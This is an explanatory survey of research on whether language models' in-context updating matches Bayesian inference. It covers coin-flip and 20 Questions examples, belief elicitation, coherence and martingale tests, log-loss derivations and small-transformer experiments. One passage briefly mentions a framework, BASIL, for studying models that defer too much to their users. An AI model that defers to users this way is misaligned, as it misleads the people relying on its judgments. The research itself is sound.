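# Does a language model's in-context updating approximate Bayesian inference, and what do hypothesis collapse and filtering do to it?

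## What does it mean for a language model to update like a Bayesian?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers train it on trillions of tokens, adjusting its weights to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model writes text by drawing a token according to its output probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model also defines a probability distribution over texts.

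After training, a language model's weights stay fixed, but its predictions still depend on the prompt. In-context updating is the change in the model's output distribution when data is added to that prompt. For example, adding a record of coin flips changes the probability that the next word is "heads". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt as a product of next-token training.

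Bayes' rule is probability theory's standard for how such predictions should change. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a practical reason to ask whether language models meet it. Researchers now use these models to propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results, and a system that overreacts to a noisy result or drops a sound hypothesis too early will choose later experiments badly.

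### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayes' rule applies to a set of hypotheses, each written θ, and a history h of observations. The prior p(θ) is the belief in a hypothesis before the data. The likelihood p(h | θ) is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The posterior p(θ | h) is the belief after the data:

p(θ | h) = p(h | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(h | θ′) p(θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one. When observations arrive one at a time, and are independent of each other once the hypothesis is given, the rule also works in steps. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next observation y:

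new belief in θ ∝ p(y | θ) × old belief in θ

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with even prior odds, and the first three flips all come up heads.

| Heads so far | Belief that the coin is fair | Belief that it favours heads | Probability of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
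| 3 | 0.196 | 0.804 | 0.741 |

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Three heads give odds of 4.096 to 1, which is the posterior of 0.804. A tail would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so a tail on the fourth flip would lower the probability of the biased coin to 0.621. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the tail could have come anywhere among the four flips with the same result. Statisticians call data like these exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

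The last column holds the posterior predictive, which is the probability of the next observation averaged over the hypotheses by their posterior weight. After three heads it is 0.196 × 0.5 + 0.804 × 0.8, or about 0.741. A next-token predictor can match this column most directly, because it outputs a prediction about the next item and no explicit θ. Some tests of Bayesian updating therefore use predictions alone. One checks the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's expected future prediction to equal the present one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning on exchangeable data.

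### Twenty Questions and open hypothesis spaces

A table can hold two hypotheses, but most real questions have far more candidate answers, and often nobody can list them all. Researchers like to study this situation with the game 20 Questions. One player, the answerer, secretly picks something, and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. The answerer must tell the truth. If every question halved the remaining candidates, twenty questions could distinguish 2²⁰ candidates, a little over a million.

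In Filbry and colleagues' version, θ is the hidden animal and the history is the list of question and answer pairs so far. The likelihood is the probability that the answerer would reply "yes" to, say, "Does it swim?" if θ were the animal. It is close to zero or one for many, but not all, combinations of animal and question. The model isn't given a list of all animals with prior probabilities, so any belief that an experimenter writes down covers a working list that the model generated. Strict Bayesian updating can only shrink this list, because a missing animal has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Filbry and colleagues let the model add new animals on every turn, and acknowledge this as a necessary departure from strict updating.

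In *BED-LLM*, a method for choosing informative questions, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) write a model's in-context belief as p_LLM(θ; h), the distribution over hypotheses θ that the model produces with the history h in its prompt. They use a semicolon instead of the usual vertical bar because this distribution need not be a conditional probability in the strict sense. For example, one can sample an animal from the model and then, with that animal in the prompt, sample the answer to "Does it swim?", or sample the answer first and then the animal. For a Bayesian, each combination of animal and answer has the same probability in either order, but for a language model the two orders generally give different probabilities. They also found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, regularly produced hypotheses that contradicted the history, and that its samples showed hypothesis collapse,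 a concentration on a few candidates when the evidence leaves many open.

### Three ways to read a model's belief

*BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying models that defer too much to their users, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates it gives when prompted, without assuming that they correspond to a hidden internal state. There are three ways to obtain these estimates. For a coin flip, an experimenter can read the probability that the network assigns to the token "heads", ask the model for the chance that the next flip lands heads, or ask for a single guess many times and count the answers.

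For a one-word answer at the standard settings, counting samples is a slower way to estimate the token probability. The two measures can differ when an answer has several wordings ("heads", "the coin landed on heads"), when the model reasons at length before it answers, or when the experimenter changes the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to explain why stated numbers can differ from both. A model's next-word probabilities in ordinary text reflect how people write about coins, and models tend to favour "heads" whatever the coin. When the model is asked for a prediction, its answer probabilities reflect what a good predictor would output, which is the likelier side every time. With the coin above, someone who always guesses heads is right 74% of the time, while someone who guesses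 heads on 74% of occasions is right only 62% of the time. A model that outputs "heads" in all of a hundred calls may therefore be predicting well, but its samples are poor evidence about the probability it would report.

Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to ask the model for the probability, since 0.74 is then the accurate answer. They concede that current models' reported probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance do not happen 70% of the time.

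A language model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 separate calls. Raising the temperature could not have helped much, because on some of the paper's targets the leading token was so far ahead that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the software allows at most 2. GPT-4o gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution, but this was easy because the prompt already contained the target. A harder comparison used 100 survey questions whose real answer distributions the model had to estimate. Asking once for the whole distribution gave an error of 0.22 against the human results, on a scale from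 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), while pooling the answers of simulated respondents gave 0.46. Jang and colleagues also traced part of the problem to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the openly documented OLMo-2 models, the sampling error rose at every stage of this training, from 0.236 to 0.442.

Other studies have also found errors in how language models sample from a given distribution. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could usually tell which coin bias had produced a set of 100 flips, but it failed to generate flips that matched a given bias. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the order of the options also affects sampling. When asked to pick uniformly among "left, right, up, down, fire", models leaned towards "up", but when the list was reordered, they leaned towards "left"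 and "right".

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) seems to contradict this, because its larger models sometimes generated samples that fitted the target even better than a true random sampler's. Independent draws scatter around their target, however, so a fit better than random suggests that the draws were not independent. A model that writes many samples in one reply can balance later entries against earlier ones, which makes the task easier than drawing one fresh sample per call. GPT-4o did nearly as well as these models when Jang and colleagues asked it for a list.

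How a study measures a model's confidence can change its conclusion about updating. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o before and after showing them evidence, using token probabilities, sampling and stated confidence. Correct evidence raised confidence on all three measures. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 0.851 to 0.943. When the evidence reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, token probabilities and sampling showed a slight rise in confidence, while stated confidence showed no significant change. Evidence that conflicted with the right answer significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated confidence. There is no settled ranking of the three methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favour each one, and finds that the best-performing method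 can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

The disagreement may be shrinking. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reveals with some noise. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted the held-out answers well, and stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of that number. Weaker models were much less predictable. The gaps that researchers found in GPT-4o and older open models may therefore overstate the problem in the strongest current models, at least for yes-or-no questions. These results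 do not extend to sampling from an open set such as all animals.

### Three claims behind the word "Bayesian"

The weakest claim is that the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, and a narrower event should never be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Someone who breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair at the stated odds but together guarantee a loss. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and whether it would not. The answers were 35% and 88%. At those prices, anyone who bought a $1 bet on each outcome would pay $1.23 and receive exactly $1. In separate chats, violations of this kind occurred in more than half of the scenarios for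 almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for the open model Gemma-4-31B. A model's beliefs are therefore better defined for a particular prompt than in general.

A coherent model can still update badly, because its probabilities can be valid both before and after the evidence without being sensibly related. The next claim, self-consistency, is that the new beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the model's own prior and likelihoods. If a model starts out 90% sure that the coin is fair, three heads should leave it about 69% sure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a score for this property, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which despite its name tests updates rather than the fit between simultaneous beliefs. Self-consistency does not require the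 model to be right. In 20 Questions, a model that wrongly assigns penguins no chance of swimming is self-consistent if it rules out the penguin after a "yes" to "Does it swim?".

The most demanding claim is that the model's posterior matches an externally correct one. Testing this requires fixing the prior and the likelihoods in advance, as in the coin problem. Filbry and colleagues do so in ProteinWorld, a set of invented protein classes with invented measurements, where the prompt supplies every distribution the model needs. 20 Questions has no external standard, because no one can specify the true probability of every answer for every animal. For that game, they took the likelihoods from the model itself, which tested its self-consistency. A model can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

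### Measuring the distance from the correct posterior

Comparing two posteriors requires a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p as the correct posterior and q as the model's, the forward divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)]

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), weights each term by p(θ), so it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no mass to a hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out.

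In the coin example, the fair coin should still have a probability of 0.196 after three heads. If a model rules it out entirely, the divergence is infinite, so Filbry and colleagues raise every probability to at least one in a million before computing it. With that floor and natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.22. It is only about 0.22 for the opposite mistake, in which the model leaves 0.196 on a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), would also be only about 0.22 for ruling out the fair coin.

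Filbry and colleagues chose the forward direction of the divergence because they judged that, in science, discarding a viable hypothesis is worse than being slow to discard a refuted one. This measure penalizes a model less for misweighting hypotheses than for discarding a viable one. In one small ProteinWorld problem, the correct posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. With reasoning off, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, a divergence of about 0.32. With reasoning on, it gave the correct values.

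### What a matching posterior leaves open

Even a divergence of zero shows only that the model's outputs match the Bayesian predictions. A lookup table that stored the Bayesian prediction for every count of heads and tails would also return 0.741 after three heads, without containing a prior or a likelihood.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that face a hidden setting, either 0 or 1, which one example reveals. Both store a correctly updated probability for the setting and report it on request, so their reports always agree. To classify a new input, one system uses the stored probability, while the other ignores it and proceeds as if the setting were 0. The second system fails whenever the setting is 1, but posterior reports alone can't reveal this difference. Wu allows that other evidence could, including evidence about a system's architecture or its intermediate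 steps. Tests of internal computation look for evidence of this kind.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with people, whose behaviour often fits Bayesian models. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) warns against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour, because a flexible enough system will generally produce outputs that look probabilistic if it learns in a world where probabilistic inference is the best way to solve problems.

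## Why would a next-token predictor behave like a Bayesian at all?

The training objective gives a reason to expect something like Bayesian inference from a language model, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. For each token y of the training text, training penalizes the network by −log q(y | h), called the log loss, where q(y | h) is the probability the network gave y after the history h. If the training text comes from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the posterior predictive for that mixture.

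### The log-loss derivation

Suppose each training sequence is generated by drawing a hidden task θ with probability p(θ) and then drawing the tokens from that task. The network receives only the tokens, not θ.

Now take all the sequences that begin with the same history h. The next token is y in a fraction p(y | h) of them, so the average loss after h is

−Σ p(y | h) log q(y | h) = H(p(· | h)) + KL(p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h))

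The sum runs over the possible next tokens. H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it does not depend on q. The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. The best output after h is therefore p(y | h), and the same holds for every history that can occur in training. The law of total probability then gives

p(y | h) = Σ p(y | θ, h) p(θ | h)

with the sum now running over tasks. Here p(θ | h) is the posterior from Bayes' rule, with each task's share of the training data as its prior, so the whole expression is the posterior predictive.

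The two coins from the previous section illustrate this. In 20,000 sequences of flips, half from the fair coin and half from the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, an average of 1,250 fair sequences and 5,120 biased ones begin with three heads. Another head follows in 625 of the fair sequences and 4,096 of the biased ones. That makes 4,721 out of 6,370, or 0.741, which is the posterior predictive from the coin table. A network that learns only how often heads follows three heads will match Bayes' rule here without computing a posterior.

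Predicting 0.741 at this point gives an average loss of 0.572 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Ignoring the three heads and predicting the overall rate of 0.65 gives 0.591. Assuming the coin is certainly the biased one and predicting 0.80 gives 0.582. This overconfidence raises the loss by only 0.010 nats, so training discourages it only weakly.

Counting stops working for long histories, because almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 flips will appear in any training set. To predict well after a record it hasn't seen, the network has to learn a rule that generalises, and the derivation does not guarantee that it will.

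### Hidden Markov models and prior-data fitted networks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) used this argument to explain why language models can learn from examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In this account, each training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, in which a nationality usually follows a name. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer the concept from the opening text, and it can infer the concept shared by a list of examples in the same way.

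They represented documents with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one, and here the concept θ sets the probabilities of the moves. Prompts are a problem for this account because they look unlike training documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump between examples can supply misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues' main theorem therefore requires the true concept θ* to be distinguishable from every other concept θ:

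Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums the expected evidence for θ* against θ over the tokens j of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of an example and from the separator between examples. When the condition holds, each further example shrinks the weight of θ relative to θ* by a roughly constant factor. As the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates on θ* and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add evidence on the left while the right side stays fixed. Concepts that fail the condition must make predictions similar to those of θ*. In these cases, under further assumptions, the bound on the extra error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the examples.

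The theorem covers only the top answer, so it does not show that the probabilities are accurate. It also assumes that the network has learned the training distribution perfectly. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by training small ones on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or had random transitions, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

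Two further results show that loss and in-context behaviour can be only loosely connected. Transformers (the network design behind most current language models) with 12 and 16 layers reached the same validation loss of 1.33, but their in-context accuracies were 81% and 85%. Reordering four examples also changed accuracy by 10–40%. Order can somewhat affect even exact Bayesian inference here, because the probability a hidden Markov model assigns to a sequence depends on the order of its tokens.

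In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a method for building Bayesian predictors. They drew a function from a chosen prior, generated a dataset from it, hid some of the labels, and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. They repeated this over many datasets and called the result a prior-data fitted network. Minimizing the log loss trains the network to approximate the posterior predictive distribution, so the method works with any prior that researchers can sample from, even if its posterior has no formula.

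They first tested it on Gaussian processes, priors over curves for which the exact posterior can be computed. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and the match improved with more training datasets. When the settings of the Gaussian process were unknown, there was no exact answer to compare with, but the network predicted held-out data better than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

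This setting is easier than language modelling in two ways. Müller and colleagues gave their transformer no information about the order of the data points, so order could not affect its predictions. They also chose the prior, whereas no one can write down the mixture of tasks behind a web-sized collection of text.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measures how close small transformers come to the Bayesian optimum. It uses tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels, where the posterior can be computed exactly and there are far too many hypotheses to memorise.

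In one task, each sequence uses a new secret matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for the next input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared, so its entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain. The entropy of a 2.67-million-weight transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new matchings. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the correct and predicted distributions, and found it was about 0.0008 nats.

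This task is a fairly weak test of Bayesian computation, because the correct answer only requires spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs. A second task is a stronger test. Each sequence comes from a new five-state hidden Markov model, whose probabilities are encoded at the start of the sequence. Predicting correctly requires maintaining a belief about the hidden state and updating it at every step. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, the average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50, with no jump just past the training length. This smooth rise suggests that the network learned a reusable update rather than memorising a separate procedure for each position.

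That small error came from a transformer tuned for the task. In a comparison of four designs, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. The table gives the average entropy errors in bits.

| Network | Secret matching | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba, which carries a running summary and chooses what to keep in it | 0.010 | 0.024 |
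| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

All four models had the same training objective, so they had the same Bayesian optimum. Yet their errors differ widely, so the transformer's success must depend on its design as well as the log loss.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the transformer, whose main operation is attention. Each position compares its query with keys from earlier positions and takes in information (values) from the positions whose keys match. The researchers describe three stages. The first layer sets up separate directions for the different inputs. In the middle layers, queries increasingly align with the keys of options that the evidence still allows. In the last layers, the attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by the remaining uncertainty. Late in training, this curve spread out while the attention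 patterns barely changed, and the errors fell most where few options were left.

The best support for this account comes from removing parts of the model. In the matching task, deleting any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In the hidden Markov task, switching off attention in the top two layers left an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. These results show that the parts are necessary, but not that each one performs the Bayesian step assigned to it.

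The geometric evidence is weaker. The average absolute cosine between first-layer keys was 0.052, where zero means they are at right angles. Agarwal and colleagues give 0.082 for random vectors, but the usual approximation, √(2/πd), gives about 0.058 in their 192 dimensions, so the keys may be hardly closer to right angles than random vectors. They leave open whether large language models contain similar structures.

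### Recovering the implied posterior

A predictor can make good predictions from a wrong posterior. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Their predictions differ only after they see the first flip.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Effiezal Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) therefore estimates the posterior itself with a technique called predictive Monte Carlo. A trained transformer receives some coin flips and generates a long continuation, one flip at a time. The fraction of heads in the completed sequence is one sample of the coin's bias. Samples from many continuations approximate the network's implied posterior, and starting from an empty prompt gives its implied prior. The method relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an infinite exchangeable sequence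 behaves as if a hidden bias had generated it, and that the long-run frequency of heads equals that bias.

Their transformer had learned from coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 32 flips with 5 heads, the exact posterior has a mean of 6/34, or 0.176. The recovered samples closely followed both this posterior and the flat prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that such samples reflect the prior the network has learned, including any errors, and that this prior may differ from the one that generated its training data.

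The method is valid only if the network's own continuations eventually behave like exchangeable data. This condition is hard to verify. Tests on TabPFN, which descends from Müller and colleagues' networks and makes predictions from small tables, have been inconclusive because they need so much computation. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method carries over to large language models.

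Kiruluta (2026), in *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning*, instead assumes a posterior from the start. The model's weights stay frozen, but Kiruluta treats its in-context behaviour as if a small hidden adjustment had shifted them, and treats each token as a noisy measurement of that adjustment. If the measurements are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, gives the exact posterior. Kiruluta uses this to prove how quickly uncertainty shrinks as informative tokens arrive, which the paper calls "covariance collapse". This is ordinary learning from evidence and is unrelated to hypothesis collapse. "Filtering" here means updating step by step, without discarding samples.

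The proofs apply to the linear Gaussian model, and the paper has only minimal experiments connecting it to real language models. The assumptions also exclude some ordinary Bayesian behaviour. In a Kalman filter, a measurement can never increase uncertainty, but in the two-coin example, a tail after three heads leaves the observer less sure which coin it is, because the probability of the biased coin falls from 0.804 to 0.621.

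### Where the derivation stops applying

The derivation identifies the best predictor for a given training mixture. Real networks can fail to learn it, and large pretrained models do violate some of the consistency conditions that exact Bayesian prediction implies.

Making a model larger does not always help much. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) used two kinds of sequence. Half followed an arbitrary matching of 16 inputs to 16 outputs, and half followed a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the correct probability of a rotation is 0.995. With ordinary number tokens, a transformer with 2.8 million weights had an entropy error of 0.12 bits. When the symbols were given new meanings in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error rose to 1.28 bits. A model 112 times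 as large still had an error of 1.17 bits.

A network trained only to decode the key did so perfectly, but one trained to decode it and then add reached 18.6% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing. The transformers also failed to learn rules of the form y = ax + b, computed modulo 17, even with ordinary number tokens. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether better training methods could succeed. Every one of these tasks had a well-defined Bayesian optimum, but the networks that failed did not learn it.

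The number of training tasks also matters, and it complicates the idea of a model's prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients, and the prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. Training used a fixed set of M tasks sampled from a Gaussian distribution.

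The transformer can be compared with two Bayesian predictors. The first has a prior over only the M training tasks and averages their coefficients, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples. The second uses the full Gaussian as its prior, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The first predictor is optimal on the training tasks. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched it and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, extra training data brought it even closer to ridge regression. It then did slightly worse than the first predictor on the training tasks and much better on new ones.

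"Non-Bayesian" in the title therefore means non-Bayesian relative to the training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but under a broader prior that the network was never explicitly given. So even a complete list of the training tasks is not enough to determine a model's prior.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain when each kind of predictor should appear. Their documents come from D topics, each with its own probabilities for K words. A specialised predictor stores the topics and infers which one the current document uses. An in-context predictor simply counts words, and after t words it gives each word a probability of

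(its count so far + 1) / (t + K)

The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on the number of topics, D. Learning the topics themselves, each with its own probabilities for K words, takes far more than D × K training tokens. After training on N documents of T tokens each, the remaining excess loss is about DK/(2NT), which is 0.005 nats when there are 100 training tokens for each topic-word probability. When there are many topics, a model should therefore learn the counting rule first and replace it with the specialised predictor later. Small transformers followed this pattern. In an experiment with 64 words, a transformer trained on 32 topics predicted new topics worse than uniform guessing, while one trained on 8,192 topics followed the counting rule on both old and new topics.

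The theory implies that a sufficiently capable network will always specialise eventually, which seems to conflict with what Raventós and colleagues saw above their threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two. It finds one threshold that depends on how fast the network memorises tasks, and a higher one that probably reflects how many tasks it can store. Above the higher threshold, longer training would not make the network specialise.

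A prompt from outside the training mixture causes a different kind of error. Suppose a network has learned only from the fair coin and the one that favours heads, and its prompt contains 100 flips with 20 heads. The exact posterior settles on the fair coin, so a network that updates correctly from its prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, although the flips suggest about 0.2. If a history almost never occurs in training, the loss hardly constrains the output, and the network need not follow any posterior. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues may have seen a case of this. They trained a transformer on eight regression tasks and gave it examples from a new one. The posterior they recovered matched neither of the two Bayesian references, and they could not tell whether the network had departed from both or the recovery method had failed.

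Finally, the models that most people use have gone through post-training, which changes the objective. Fine-tuning on sample answers still minimises log loss, but over a narrower mixture of text. Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward. If the reward is one point for each correct guess about a coin, the best policy is the one described earlier, which always names the likelier side. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this softens the effect without removing it. The optimum then becomes

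q_new(y) ∝ q(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the expected reward for the answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the probability of answering "heads" after three heads rises from 0.741 to 0.997. The same pressure can reduce the diversity of sampled hypotheses.

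## Do in-context predictions pass the consistency tests that Bayesian learning implies?

No one knows a large language model's prior, so an experimenter usually cannot compute the posterior it should reach. But some consequences of Bayes' rule hold for any prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions cannot depend on that order, and a Bayesian cannot expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction. Language models have failed tests of both properties, but the failures vary greatly in size, and some may have causes other than poor learning from evidence.

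### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of a sequence of flips is equally probable, even though each flip is evidence about the next. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats exchangeability as an assumption about the source of the data, not about the network. A network's predictions can depend on the order of the data even when the data are exchangeable.

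By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeability would be a complete test of Bayesian prediction for coin flips, but no experiment can check every reordering of every sequence. Researchers therefore test its consequences. The martingale property is one of them, and it follows from Bayes' rule in two steps. Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, so that the predicted probability of heads after the history h is Σ θ p(θ | h). Now average the next prediction over the possible outcomes y of the coming flip:

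Σ_y p(y | h) Σ_θ θ p(θ | h, y) = Σ_θ θ Σ_y p(θ, y | h) = Σ_θ θ p(θ | h)

The first step uses Bayes' rule in the form p(y | h) p(θ | h, y) = p(θ, y | h). The second sums over the outcomes of a future flip, which leaves the current prediction.

In the two-coin example, the prediction after three heads is 0.741. A fourth head would raise it to 0.760, and a tail would lower it to 0.686. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities of 0.741 and 0.259, is again 0.741. For this to hold, the weights must be the predictor's own probabilities. If the coin is the biased one, heads come up 80% of the time and the prediction correctly rises on average. Experimenters therefore let the model generate the future flips itself.

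The table compares four predictors that have all seen three heads.

| Predictor | Does the order of past flips matter? | Present prediction | Expected next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the two coins | No | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| The same Bayesian with its odds squared | No | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| Running average that starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new flip | Yes | 0.744 | 0.744 |
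| Predictor that gives 0.8 to whichever side came up last | Yes | 0.800 | 0.680 |

The last predictor clearly fails, and no prior over coin biases could produce its predictions. Yet those predictions are exactly right for a source that repeats its previous outcome 80% of the time. A failed martingale test therefore rules out Bayesian learning that treats the data as exchangeable, but not Bayesian learning under some other assumption about the data.

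Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds in a two-way choice, which also breaks the martingale property, though the drift here is only 0.01. The underlying learning is still perfect, so failing the martingale test does not show that a model has learned incorrectly from the evidence.

Passing these tests is only limited evidence of Bayesian learning. The running average passes one of them, but its prediction depends on the order of the data. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 0.48 after a head and then a tail, and to 0.52 after a tail and then a head. A predictor that always answers 0.5 passes both tests without learning from the data.

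### Coin flips, numbers and patient records

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to language models. In their motivating example, a drug company has trial results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest one at a time. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the forecast for any real patient. If they do, the company can get different forecasts depending on which missing result it fills in first. Falck and colleagues call such changes introspective hallucinations.

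They put synthetic data in the prompt, let the model continue the sequence many times, and computed two statistics from the continuations. One compares the average of the first generated value with the average of later values. For data on a continuous scale, they also compared the averages of the squares, which reveal a changing spread. The other statistic checks whether a generated value predicts the drift that follows it:

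E[(Z_{j+k+1} − Z_{j+1}) Z_j | h] = 0

Here Z_j is the value generated at position j. The predictor that follows the last flip would fail this check, because a head makes another head much more likely on the next flip than ten flips later.

Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model with a nearly flat prior and counted a violation when the language model's statistic fell outside the Bayesian model's 95% interval. In one coin experiment, replacing the flat prior with a strongly skewed one moved the interval by only about 0.0001, so the language model's unknown prior hardly matters here. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

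| Data in the prompt | Observed values | Generated values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly inside the interval, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease, described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

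The violations in long continuations are hard to interpret. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of losing track of the task, it will lose track within 25 steps in 22% of continuations and within 100 steps in 63%. Falck and colleagues saw such breakdowns in early trials, so they relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on normally distributed numbers and patient records occurred despite these precautions.

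They also tested whether uncertainty shrinks at the rate Bayesian inference implies. They estimated the coin's bias from the generated flips in each continuation and measured the spread of these estimates across continuations. For a Bayesian, the spread after n observed flips is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many flips should halve it. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Caution alone cannot explain the slower rate, because the spread would still shrink as 1/√n for a Bayesian who counted each flip as half a flip. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not quite match it.

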